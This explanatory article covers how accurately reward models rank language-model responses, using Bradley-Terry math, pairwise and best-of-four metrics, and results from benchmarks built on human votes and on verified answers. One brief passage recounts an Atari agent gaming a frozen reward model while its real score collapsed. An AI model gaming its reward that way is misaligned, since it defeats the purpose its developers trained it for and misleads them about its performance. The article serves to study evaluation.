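# How accurately reward models rank responses, judged by human choices and by verified answers

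## What a reward model is and how its accuracy is measured

A reward model is a model trained to score a language model's responses to prompts, with higher scores meant for better responses. Developers build one because no formula can measure the qualities they want in a response, such as helpfulness. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) notes that listing every relevant quality in advance and scoring each one would be onerous. Developers instead fit a single overall score to examples of which responses people chose.

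Developers use the score in place of human judgement where asking people would be too slow. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe three such uses in *RewardBench 2*. Developers sample many responses to a set of prompts, rank them by score and keep the best as new training data. In reinforcement learning, the policy model (the language model that developers train with the reward model's scores) writes responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In best-of-N selection, the policy model produces N responses and the user gets the one with the highest score, with no change to the model's weights. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds automated evaluation. All of these uses depend on how the scores rank the responses, so a wrong ranking directly affects the result.

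### From preference pairs to scores

The training data come from comparisons, which people find easier and make more reliably than numerical ratings. An annotator typically sees one prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Some projects also record how strong the preference was, or have annotators rank four or more responses at once. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers reduce these judgments to preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

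To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from match results. It makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference between two scores. For a prompt $x$, responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a score $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

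Suppose the first response scores 2.0 and the second scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82, that a person picks the first response.

Training compares this probability with the choice the annotator actually made. The loss for one pair is

$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

The loss is ln(1 + e^−1.5), about 0.20, if the annotator chose the response that scored 2.0, and ln(1 + e^1.5), about 1.70, if the annotator chose the other one. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. The strength of the adjustment on each pair equals the probability that the formula gave to the rejected response, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. The adjustment is therefore strongest on pairs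 that the reward model ranks wrongly and on pairs whose label is a mistake, because the loss is calculated the same way for both.

Both formulas use only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to each score changes neither result, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, by its calibration (whether responses given an 80 percent chance of winning win 80 percent of the time), and by what happens when developers use it.

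The meaning of the 82 percent depends on an assumption about annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula by assuming that each response has one fixed value. Each annotator perceives that value plus a private bias for that response, and picks the response with the higher perceived value. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the result is the Bradley-Terry probability. On this reading, 82 percent of annotators would pick the first response, and the 18 percent who pick the second would not be making a mistake. Even a reward model with exactly the right scores would therefore disagree with 18 percent of the labels on pairs like this one.

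The same paper points out that preference datasets contain little evidence about each response, which usually appears in only one comparison. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models, 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, enough to estimate a separate score for each model. A reward model instead has to predict a response's score from features of the text, so its accuracy on unseen responses depends on whether those features still track quality there.

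### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model outputs one number per response and no written reasoning. Developers build one by adding a linear layer to an existing language model, often in place of the layers that predict the next word. The linear layer multiplies each number in the model's internal representation of the prompt and response by a learned weight, then adds the results to get the score.

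A generative reward model is a language model trained to write out a judgement before it gives a score or a choice. It may score one response at a time or compare two side by side. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey, also describes hybrids that produce both a number and a critique. Side-by-side choices can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which can't happen when each response gets a scalar score.

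Wu's generative category includes general language models prompted to act as judges. These were not trained as reward models, and their results are useful mainly for comparison. Many result tables also list implicit reward models, which are language models trained directly on preference pairs. Their score for a response is a multiple of the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under a reference model, usually the same model before that training.

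### Two ways of counting, and a conversion

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[r(x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) > r(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Chance is 50 percent. Researchers differ over ties. Lambert and colleagues count a win only when the chosen response scores strictly higher, while Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give half a point for equal scores. Scalar reward models almost never produce a tie, so for them the choice hardly matters. It can matter a good deal for a judge that hands out whole-number marks. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, a test of whether reward models fit responses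 to the style a user requests, report 43.8 percent for a general language model prompted to mark responses one at a time. That is below chance, and ties counted as losses are the likely reason.

Best-of-four accuracy is the share of prompts on which the one right response outscores three wrong ones. Over $M$ prompts,

$$\text{best-of-four accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \prod_{j=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}\left[r(x_i, y_i^{\text{right}}) > r(x_i, y_{i,j}^{\text{wrong}})\right]$$

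Because the comparison results are multiplied together, losing a single comparison fails the whole prompt. A random scorer would pass 25 percent of prompts on average, and Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because the lower random baseline leaves more room between a random scorer and a good one.

One result from their tests shows how much the two measures can differ. The scalar reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B reached a best-of-four accuracy of 66.3 percent on prompts with precise instructions. At that rate, it would fail on 337 of 1,000 such prompts, which contain 3,000 comparisons between a right and a wrong response. Each failure involves one to three lost comparisons, so the model would lose between 337 and 1,011 in total. The best-of-four figure alone therefore only places the pairwise error between 11.2 and 33.7 percent, or the pairwise accuracy between 66.3 and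 88.8 percent.

Zhou and Li published both measures for the same reward models on the same responses, so readers can see where a real case falls in such a range.

| Case | Best-of-four accuracy | Pairwise accuracy | Lost comparisons per failed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on Zhou and Li's test | 49.2% | 70.0% | 1.8 |
| The 66.3% example | 66.3% | between 66.3% and 88.8% | between 1 and 3 |

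If errors on the three comparisons were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 70.0 percent would imply a best-of-four accuracy of 34.3 percent. The measured 49.2 percent is much higher because all three comparisons share the same right response. When the reward model scores that response too low, the response tends to lose several comparisons at once, so the errors are concentrated in fewer prompts. The degree of concentration varies. In Zhou and Li's results, two ways of getting scores from the same 7-billion-parameter language model differed by 3.1 percentage points in pairwise accuracy but only 0.3 points in best-of-four accuracy.

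Scores from the two formats therefore cannot be compared directly. A reward model that scores 88 percent on pairs and 66 percent on sets of four may get individual comparisons wrong at the same rate in both tests.

### What "held-out" can mean

Test data are held-out if researchers did not use them in training. In the least demanding test, researchers set aside some pairs from the same collection as the training data, so the annotators, the source of the prompts and the models that wrote the responses are the same. High accuracy on these pairs shows little beyond the fact that the reward model did not simply memorise its training data.

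New annotators make the test harder because a reward model's score predicts the choices of the raters who produced its training data. Other raters may weigh detail against brevity differently, which Sun and colleagues describe as having biases from another distribution. Even a reward model that fitted the original raters perfectly would make errors where the new raters' preferences differ, though this argument is theoretical.

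New prompts can change how people weigh familiar qualities, but they can also cover subjects or tasks for which the reward model may have seen no comparisons. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) isolates this second effect by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, with the same people labelling both. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* that fixed test sets, labelled in advance, cover too little of what users ask.

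Responses from new models are usually the hardest case, because they change the text that the reward model scores. Phrasing and layout that went with good responses in training may go with bad ones from another model. An early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), compared the effects of changing prompts and responses by machine-translating parts of a test of English summaries into French, Spanish and German. The small reward model it tested had a pairwise accuracy of 72.3 percent on the original English. Translating only the prompts lowered accuracy to 70.3 percent, translating only the responses lowered it to 65.7 percent, and translating both lowered it to 64.4 percent. Translation is a crude substitute for a new model's writing, so the order of the drops is more informative than their exact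 sizes.

How much accuracy drops also depends on the type of reward model. Razin and colleagues trained reward models to score agreement with a statement above disagreement, then tested them on unseen statements. Both linear-layer and implicit reward models ranked every pair correctly when the responses kept their original wording. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the linear-layer models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2 percent correctly.

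Training a policy model leads to this hardest case because the model's responses keep changing during training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set the goal of a reward model that stays accurate in situations the agent has never visited. It also gave an example of failure, in which an Atari agent drove up its score from a frozen reward model while its real game score collapsed. For language models, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may be misleading when the policy model's responses differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

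### Human choice and verified correctness

Both accuracy measures depend on labels that mark the right response. The two main sources of these labels are human choice, where the right response is the one people picked, and verified correctness, where the label is based on a known answer, a program's check or a test suite.

Human choices and verified answers can disagree about which response is better. In an invented example, a user asks how many prime numbers lie between 20 and 30. One response reads "Two: 23 and 29." The other explains what a prime number is, lists the candidates, overlooks that 27 is divisible by 3, and concludes that there are three. Suppose seven out of ten annotators choose the longer response because it seems more thorough and they don't check the list. A reward model scores it 1.8 and the shorter response 0.9. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that gap into a 71 percent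 probability that an annotator prefers the longer response, close to the 70 percent who did. The reward model has ranked the pair correctly according to the majority's choice, but wrongly according to the verified answer.

The reasons annotators write down partly show how often they consider correctness. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences, counts keywords in these reasons. Words associated with correctness appear in 62.4 percent of the reasons for science and mathematics prompts and 55.1 percent for code prompts, while words about length or detail appear in 33.5 and 38.0 percent, respectively. Keyword counts are rough, and an annotator may well have checked an answer without mentioning it, but the counts suggest that annotators weigh correctness against other considerations even where answers can be checked.

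Presentation can also decide which response people prefer when accuracy is about equal. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) compared a human's annotations of ableist language with an AI system's. Participants agreed with the two sets at similar rates when judging sentence by sentence. When asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9 percent chose the AI system's and 23.4 percent chose the human's. The study links this gap to style and structure.

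The accuracy a good reward model should reach also depends on how the better answer was determined. Where one answer is verifiably better, Lambert and colleagues expect a good reward model to choose it every time. For older test sets built on human choices, they cite ceilings of 60 to 70 percent, because annotators disagree with one another. An accuracy of 70 percent could therefore be about as good as possible on one of those sets, but on verified pairs it would mean that the reward model scored the wrong answer at least as high as the right one in 30 percent of cases.

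## Accuracy on human choices

Reward models usually agree with people's choices on 57 to 76 percent of unseen pairs of responses. A few results are above 80 percent, all from reward models trained on labels collected in much the same way as the test labels. A figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who labelled the test and how.

### Tests on the developer's own annotators

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post a person would prefer. OpenAI hired annotators through a freelancing site and two labelling services, gave them detailed instructions and regular feedback, and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers.

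The team then tested the reward models on summaries of news articles, which the training comparisons did not include. The smaller model agreed with the annotators on 62.4 percent of pairs and the larger one on 66.5 percent. Annotators agreed with each other on 66.9 percent.

Other tests in the same paper show that accuracy depends heavily on which pairs the reward model ranks. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97.2 percent of the time. When annotators improved a summary with a minimal edit, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8 percent of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1 percent of the time. The reward models agreed with annotators only 62 percent of the time on pairs of summaries written by policy models that OpenAI had already trained with human feedback. Of the pairs tested,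 these are the closest to what a reward model has to rank during further training.

Two years later, OpenAI measured how a reward model's accuracy changes when the annotators change. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow users' instructions. About 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 preference pairs per ranking. The researchers split the prompts by user, so no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test data.

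To measure accuracy on new annotators, the researchers divided their annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels from four groups and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until every group had been the test group. Accuracy was 72.4 percent (±0.4) on annotators whose labels were in the training data and 69.6 percent (±0.9) on those whose labels were not. The two ranges do not overlap, so the small loss of 2.8 points is probably real.

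The test group was also fairly similar to the others. Its members belonged to the same team, worked from the same instructions and could ask questions in the same chat room. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accuracy would change with people from outside the project. OpenAI hired another set of annotators without screening them, but used them to judge InstructGPT's responses, not to test the reward model.

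Anthropic extended this kind of test to conversations. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers talked with a language model and picked the more helpful of two responses at every turn, or the more harmful one if their task was to provoke harmful behaviour. Each doubling of the amount of data or the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The reward models were somewhat more accurate on the first turn than on later turns, where accuracy stayed nearly constant. A test with only single-turn prompts may therefore slightly overstate accuracy in longer conversations.

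All of these results are from 2022 or earlier and do not measure the accuracy of the reward models that OpenAI and Anthropic use today.

### Strong and weak preferences

Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen response, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's language models of that name, reports accuracy at each step for two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Both were most accurate on the "significantly better" pairs, and their accuracy fell gradually as the responses became more alike.

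Part of this decline comes from the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model with exactly the right scores would match about 95 percent of the labels on pairs with a score gap of 3.0, 73 percent with a gap of 1.0, and 55 percent with a gap of 0.2. The reward model's own errors are also more likely to reverse the ranking of close pairs. If it scores the better response 0.3 too low, it still ranks the pair correctly when the true gap is 3.0, but not when the gap is 0.2.

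Average accuracy therefore depends on the mix of strong and weak preferences in the test. A hypothetical reward model might be right on 90 percent of strong preferences and 55 percent of weak ones. It would score 72.5 percent on a test with equal numbers of both, but 62 percent if only a fifth were strong. Researchers change this mix when they drop ties, discard pairs on which annotators disagree, or choose responses from language models of similar ability.

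The Meta team emphasises that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. This is plausible when the two responses in a weak-preference pair are about equally good, because choosing the wrong one does little harm. It is less convincing when one response contains a serious mistake that is hard to notice, because an annotator who misses the mistake may also record a weak preference.

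People can clearly prefer one of two similarly worded responses. In OpenAI's test with summaries that differed only by minimal edits, people favoured the improved version more than four times out of five, and the reward model chose it almost as often.

### Votes from strangers

Developers' own annotators share instructions and often a workplace culture. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), tested reward models on the choices of people who share neither, using votes from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site write their own prompts, vote without knowing which language models they are comparing, and can declare a tie. The votes form the human-preference half of a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

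The researchers sampled 50,000 of these votes so that 20 popular language models appeared equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, then drew 16,038 pairs from the rest. The votes come from 6,120 people, about 2.6 each, so no single person's taste has much weight. The prompts are in more than 121 languages, and 55 percent of them are in English. The researchers emphasised language models that had already gone through preference training because they expected those models' responses to be harder for reward models to rank. Ties do not count towards accuracy.

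The table shows selected results. The last column gives the rank correlation between two rankings of the 20 language models, one based on the scorer's choices and one on people's votes. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Rank correlation over 20 language models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge (for comparison) | 67.7% | 0.96 |
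| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| Length-only baseline | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |

Athene-RM-70B was the most accurate of the thirteen reward models in the test, and the median accuracy was 61.0 percent. Five of the models scored below the baseline that uses only response length. One of the five was NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, but it trailed the baseline by only half a point, which is small enough to be chance. General models prompted to act as judges did only slightly better than the best reward model, and an ensemble of several of them reached 68.6 percent.

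Accuracy hardly varied with the kind of prompt. Athene-RM-70B scored between 66.4 and 66.9 percent on hard prompts, easy prompts, coding and instruction following, and 68.6 percent on mathematics. GPT-4o's score rose more on mathematics, to 72.6 percent, probably because some voters check mathematical answers, which helps a judge that can solve the problem. Similarity between the responses also made little difference. Athene-RM-70B scored 65.8 percent on pairs that the researchers classed as similar, less than a percentage point below its overall figure.

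Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, in the last row of the table, had the lowest accuracy of all thirteen reward models but put the 20 language models in almost the same order as the voters did. This can happen because pairwise accuracy counts every error equally, whether or not the errors favour particular language models. Each language model appears in roughly 1,600 pairs, so errors that fall evenly on all of them pull every win rate towards 50 percent without changing the order much. The length-only baseline has higher accuracy but produces a poor order because its errors always favour the models that write longer responses.

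These scores describe reward models from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may do better. Higher scores on the same pairs would need careful interpretation, because the votes have been public since 2024 and, as Frick and colleagues acknowledge, developers may end up training on them. They propose collecting fresh votes from the same site, which would also bring in responses from newer language models.

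### Labels from several annotators

In Preference Proxy Evaluations, each label is one person's vote. CheemsBench, a Chinese-language test from *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), combines several people's judgements for each prompt. It has 1,146 prompts from public datasets and 1,346 instructions from real users, each with five responses from different language models.

Annotators compared the responses three at a time. Five such comparisons, given to different people, cover all ten pairs among the five responses, and half of the pairs come up twice. The judgements can conflict, for example when one annotator puts A above B, another puts B above C and a third puts C above A. An algorithm merges the responses in each such cycle into an unordered group, then ranks the groups. The test consists of the pairs that remain ordered, 7,838 for the public prompts and 9,762 for the user instructions.

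With five responses per prompt, there could have been 11,460 and 13,460 pairs. About 30 percent dropped out because annotators judged the responses equal or their judgements conflicted. Many of those pairs would have been hard to predict, so CheemsBench should be easier than a test on single votes, and the scores are higher.

The best scalar reward model from outside the team was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scored 75.4 percent on the public prompts and 74.8 percent on the user instructions. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 75.0 and 72.2 percent, and the generative reward model Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B scored 75.5 and 73.1 percent. Most of the leading models did worse on the user instructions. The researchers attribute this to the instructions differing more from the training data. The reward models ranked responses relatively well on reasoning tasks but poorly on tasks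 that test understanding.

Wen and colleagues also counted how often a reward model ordered every pair for a prompt correctly. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B did so for 32.9 percent of the public prompts. With nearly seven pairs per prompt, the figure would have been only about 15 percent if errors were independent. The errors therefore cluster on certain prompts, as in Zhou and Li's results.

Three reward models appear in both CheemsBench and Preference Proxy Evaluations. The CHEEMS paper also gives their accuracy on RewardBench, a 2024 test by Lambert and colleagues. RewardBench uses selected pairs of responses with hand-verified labels, including correct code paired with buggy code, so one response is usually clearly better.

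| Reward model | RewardBench | CheemsBench, public prompts | CheemsBench, user instructions | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 56.6% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 90.4% | 71.5% | 67.7% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.4% | 73.4% | 68.9% | 59.1% |

All three models lose between 16 and 23 points from RewardBench to CheemsBench, and score lower still on the Arena votes. Clearer pairs in RewardBench and fewer contested pairs in CheemsBench could explain much of these drops, but not why the Skywork model comes first on RewardBench and CheemsBench and last on the Arena votes. If the Arena pairs were only harder, all three models should do worse but stay in roughly the same order.

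The people judging responses in the two tests probably had somewhat different preferences. In CheemsBench, the chosen responses are slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones (437 against 454 characters for the public prompts). On the Arena votes, always picking the longer response gives nearly 60 percent accuracy. A reward model that does not favour length would lose less accuracy for this reason on CheemsBench than on the Arena votes. The tests also differ in language and in the selection of responses, so length may explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

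### Preferences of a single user

People's preferences can depend on things the prompt doesn't mention. For example, two people can ask the same question about a film and want different things from the answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 pairs of responses in which the better one depends on what the individual user wants. The prompts come from a dataset that records each user's earlier questions and the points a good answer for that user should cover.

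Gemini-3-Flash, a general language model from Google, wrote both responses in every pair. It wrote the chosen response using the user's list of points, and the rejected one under instructions to avoid those points. Five annotators scored the responses, and a final checker oversaw rewrites of those that fell short. The labels therefore show whether a response meets a user's known wishes, not which of the two a person freely chose, as the Arena votes do.

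No model scored above 76 percent in any of the three subject areas.

| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, prompted (for comparison) | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| internlm2-7b-reward (scalar) | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| R3-Qwen3-14B-14k (generative) | 66.9% | 70.1% | 71.9% |

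The researchers normally gave the reward models only the prompt and the two responses. They left out the user's history because standard reward models aren't trained to use it, and adding it in raw form lowered accuracy. Without it, the models lacked information about what the user wanted, which accounts for part of the shortfall. The researchers also fine-tuned reward models with methods designed for personalization, but those models scored only between 49 and 68 percent. The dataset has just one prompt per user, which puts methods that learn from several prompts at a disadvantage.

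Most models did far better than chance even without the user's history. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between individual wishes and what people generally like. On society and culture, their annotators also rated the chosen responses as more helpful, with an average of 4.97 out of 5 against 4.30 for the rejected ones. The gap was much wider for how well the responses met the user's own wishes (4.93 against 1.49), but a reward model could still rank some pairs correctly from general quality alone. The accuracies may therefore overstate how well the models predict individual taste.

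### The advantage of familiar labels

A developer's own test usually has the same annotators, source of prompts and language models as the training data, so a reward model can gain accuracy by learning habits of those annotators that other people don't share. A reward model should therefore do better on its developer's test than other developers' reward models do.

Meta's reward models had the highest accuracy on Meta's internal test sets. The helpfulness model was the most accurate on the helpfulness test set, and the safety model was the most accurate on the safety test set. *Llama 2* describes Meta's lead over the rival models as expected, since those models were not trained on Meta's data.

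The CHEEMS team measured a similar advantage. It trained a reward model on Chinese preference data labelled by annotators under the same procedure as CheemsBench, plus a larger set labelled by GPT-4o. The team cleaned the GPT-4o labels with a reward model trained on the human ones. The final model scored 85.7 percent on CheemsBench's public prompts and 83.2 percent on its user instructions, 10.2 and 8.4 points ahead of the best outside models. On RewardBench, an English benchmark with labels from other sources, it scored 91.9 percent, behind Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at 93.8 percent.

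The advantage appears when different reward models are compared on the same test. A single model can still score higher on another test than on its developer's own. The CHEEMS model did so on RewardBench, probably because RewardBench has more pairs with an obvious answer. InstructGPT's reward model scored 72.4 percent, higher than Athene-RM-70B's 66.6 percent on the Arena votes. This does not show that the older model was better, because the prompts, responses and annotators were all different.

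*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing two reward models on the same pairs. It uses a private reward model to score responses from 18 language models. LM Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, trained this 32-billion-parameter model on more than five million human preference pairs. To check it, the researchers compared its scores, and those of a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, with held-out human votes, excluding ties. The last row of the table pools the four kinds of prompt, weighted by the number of pairs.

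| Prompts | Pairs | Private reward model | Public reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% | 16.6 points |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% | 16.7 points |
| Other expert subjects | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% | 6.0 points |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% | 14.6 points |
| All | 891 | 75.3% | 61.9% | 13.4 points |

The samples are small, and with 195 coding pairs, the public model's 57.3 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so its true accuracy could be barely above chance. The differences for coding, mathematics and everyday requests are too large to be sampling error, but the 6-point difference on other expert subjects might be due to chance. The public model's overall accuracy of 61.9 percent is close to the older reward models' median of 61.0 percent on Arena votes. The two figures come from different votes and different language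 models, so they cannot show whether reward models have improved since 2024.

The private model had two advantages, its size and its training data, and earlier results suggest that size mattered less. On the Arena votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations, Athene-RM-70B was only 2.0 points more accurate than Athene-RM-8B, despite having almost nine times as many parameters. Stiennon and colleagues found a gain of about 1.8 points per doubling of model size, which would be 3.6 points for the two doublings from 8 to 32 billion parameters. If either estimate carries over, size explains perhaps 2 to 4 of the 13.4 points.

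Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the training data. LM Arena could use votes from its own site, which is also the source of the test pairs. The private model may have learned what the site's voters like, or it may have benefited from millions of extra comparisons. The DualEval results cannot separate these explanations. That would require testing both reward models on choices by people who have never voted on Chatbot Arena.

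The choice of reward model also strongly affected the ranking of the 18 language models. When Li and colleagues ranked them by the private model's scores alone, the rank correlation with the public Arena leaderboards was between 0.85 and 0.87 for coding, mathematics and expert subjects. With the public model's scores, it fell to 0.51 for coding, 0.54 for mathematics and 0.25 for expert subjects. It fell most in expert subjects, where the two reward models were closest in pairwise accuracy. The leaderboards are based on votes from the same site, which gave the private model an advantage here too.

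## Accuracy on answers known to be right or wrong

Accuracy on human choices reflects both a reward model's errors and disagreement among the people who made the choices. Tests with right and wrong answers remove most of that disagreement, but reward models still make many errors. On RewardBench 2, the leading reward model picks the right response out of four for 98 percent of prompts when the wrong responses are off topic, but for 66 percent when they break a precise instruction. When the same language model wrote both the right and the wrong response, most reward models choose correctly in 55 to 64 percent of pairs.

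### Where the labels come from

Some benchmarks use questions that already have an answer key. Researchers have a language model answer each question and compare its final answer with the key. This doesn't check the reasoning, so if the model guesses the right letter on a multiple-choice question, its response counts as right even if the explanation is nonsense.

A program can check whether a response follows an instruction such as a word limit or a ban on the letter u. The result is exact but covers only that instruction, so a response can pass and still be a poor answer. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so code that passes may still fail on other inputs. Labels from answer keys, programs and unit tests all count as verified correctness because they don't depend on anyone's preference.

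Questions from real users usually have no answer key. Researchers can sample many answers from several language models and treat the most common one as correct, but it can be wrong if the models share a misconception. These answers should be called verified only if a person then checks each one.

Another method uses two language models to judge a response and keeps the label only if they agree. This removes errors that only one model makes, but not errors they share, so agreement alone does not verify the label.

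Researchers can also spoil a response on purpose, for example by telling a language model to include a subtle factual error or to answer a slightly different question. The attempt can fail, and the unspoiled response may contain errors of its own, so the labels are only good guesses unless someone checks each pair. Spoiled responses may also be too easy to spot. When Malik and colleagues compared sources of wrong answers, reward models had the most difficulty with errors that language models had made without being told to.

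### The first RewardBench and its saturation

Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench (2024) contains 2,985 preference pairs in four sections. Chat (358 pairs) mostly pairs a strong language model's response with a weaker model's. Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions and responses that other researchers had designed to fool language models acting as judges. Safety (740) tests whether a reward model prefers refusals of dangerous requests but not of harmless ones. Reasoning (1,431) combines 984 pairs of correct and buggy programs with 447 mathematics pairs.

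In the mathematics pairs, the right response is a human reference solution and the wrong one comes from a language model. A reward model could therefore rank many of these pairs correctly by distinguishing human writing from machine writing, without evaluating the mathematics.

ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 led the open models in the 2024 paper with an overall score of 89.0. It scored 96.9 percent on Chat, 92.2 percent on Safety and 97.3 percent on Reasoning, but only 76.8 percent on Chat Hard. The overall score also included older test sets built on human choices, which counted half as much as each main section and on which ArmoRM scored 74.3 percent. Averaging only the four main sections gives 90.8, close to the 90.4 reported in later papers. The score therefore rose from 89.0 to 90.4 mostly because of a change in what the average includes.

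RewardBench soon stopped distinguishing between good reward models. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists ten scalar reward models, seven of which score between 93.1 and 95.1 percent on RewardBench. The same seven score between 62.9 and 73.4 percent on JudgeBench, a harder test of objective correctness.

Some developers may also have tuned their models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues suggest this possibility because they found that scores on RewardBench and its successor were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves.

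### Building RewardBench 2

About 70 percent of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased ones that people typed to chatbots and agreed to share. Malik and colleagues started from around 3,000 candidates, removed unsuitable ones by hand, and checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used benchmarks. The responses come from 20 language models and some human writers. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones.

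| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong responses | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Agreement between two language models, with spot checks |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a checkable constraint | A program, plus a manual check of quality |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong answer | Majority vote, plus a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request they should decline | GPT-4o applying written criteria, plus manual checks |
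| Focus | 495 | They answer a different question | Construction, with a manual check of the method |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answer to a question with several right ones | Manual checks |

To label responses for factuality, GPT-4o first sorted them into accurate and inaccurate, and the researchers grouped them into sets of four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set. The researchers discarded the roughly 30 percent of sets on which the two models disagreed. In slightly more than half of the remaining sets, the errors come from a model that was instructed to make subtle mistakes.

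Using GPT-4o to label test answers may favour reward models trained on its labels. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two collections of preference pairs. With all five, the collection labelled by GPT-4o gave higher factuality accuracy, by 8.5 to 12.9 points. These reward models could be better at detecting errors, but part of the gain may come from agreeing with GPT-4o's judgement, including its mistakes.

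For precise instructions, the researchers added a constraint to each prompt, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. All four responses to a prompt come from the same language model. Otherwise, a weak model's response might satisfy the constraint while a strong model's better-written one missed it, and the right choice would be debatable. The researchers dropped constraints that forced bad writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

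The mathematics prompts range from middle-school geometry to university calculus and chemistry. Several language models answered each prompt five times, and the most common answer served as the provisional answer key. A small language model then compared responses with the key, because simple text matching fails with rounding, units and long answers. The small model also made mistakes, so the researchers checked every item by hand.

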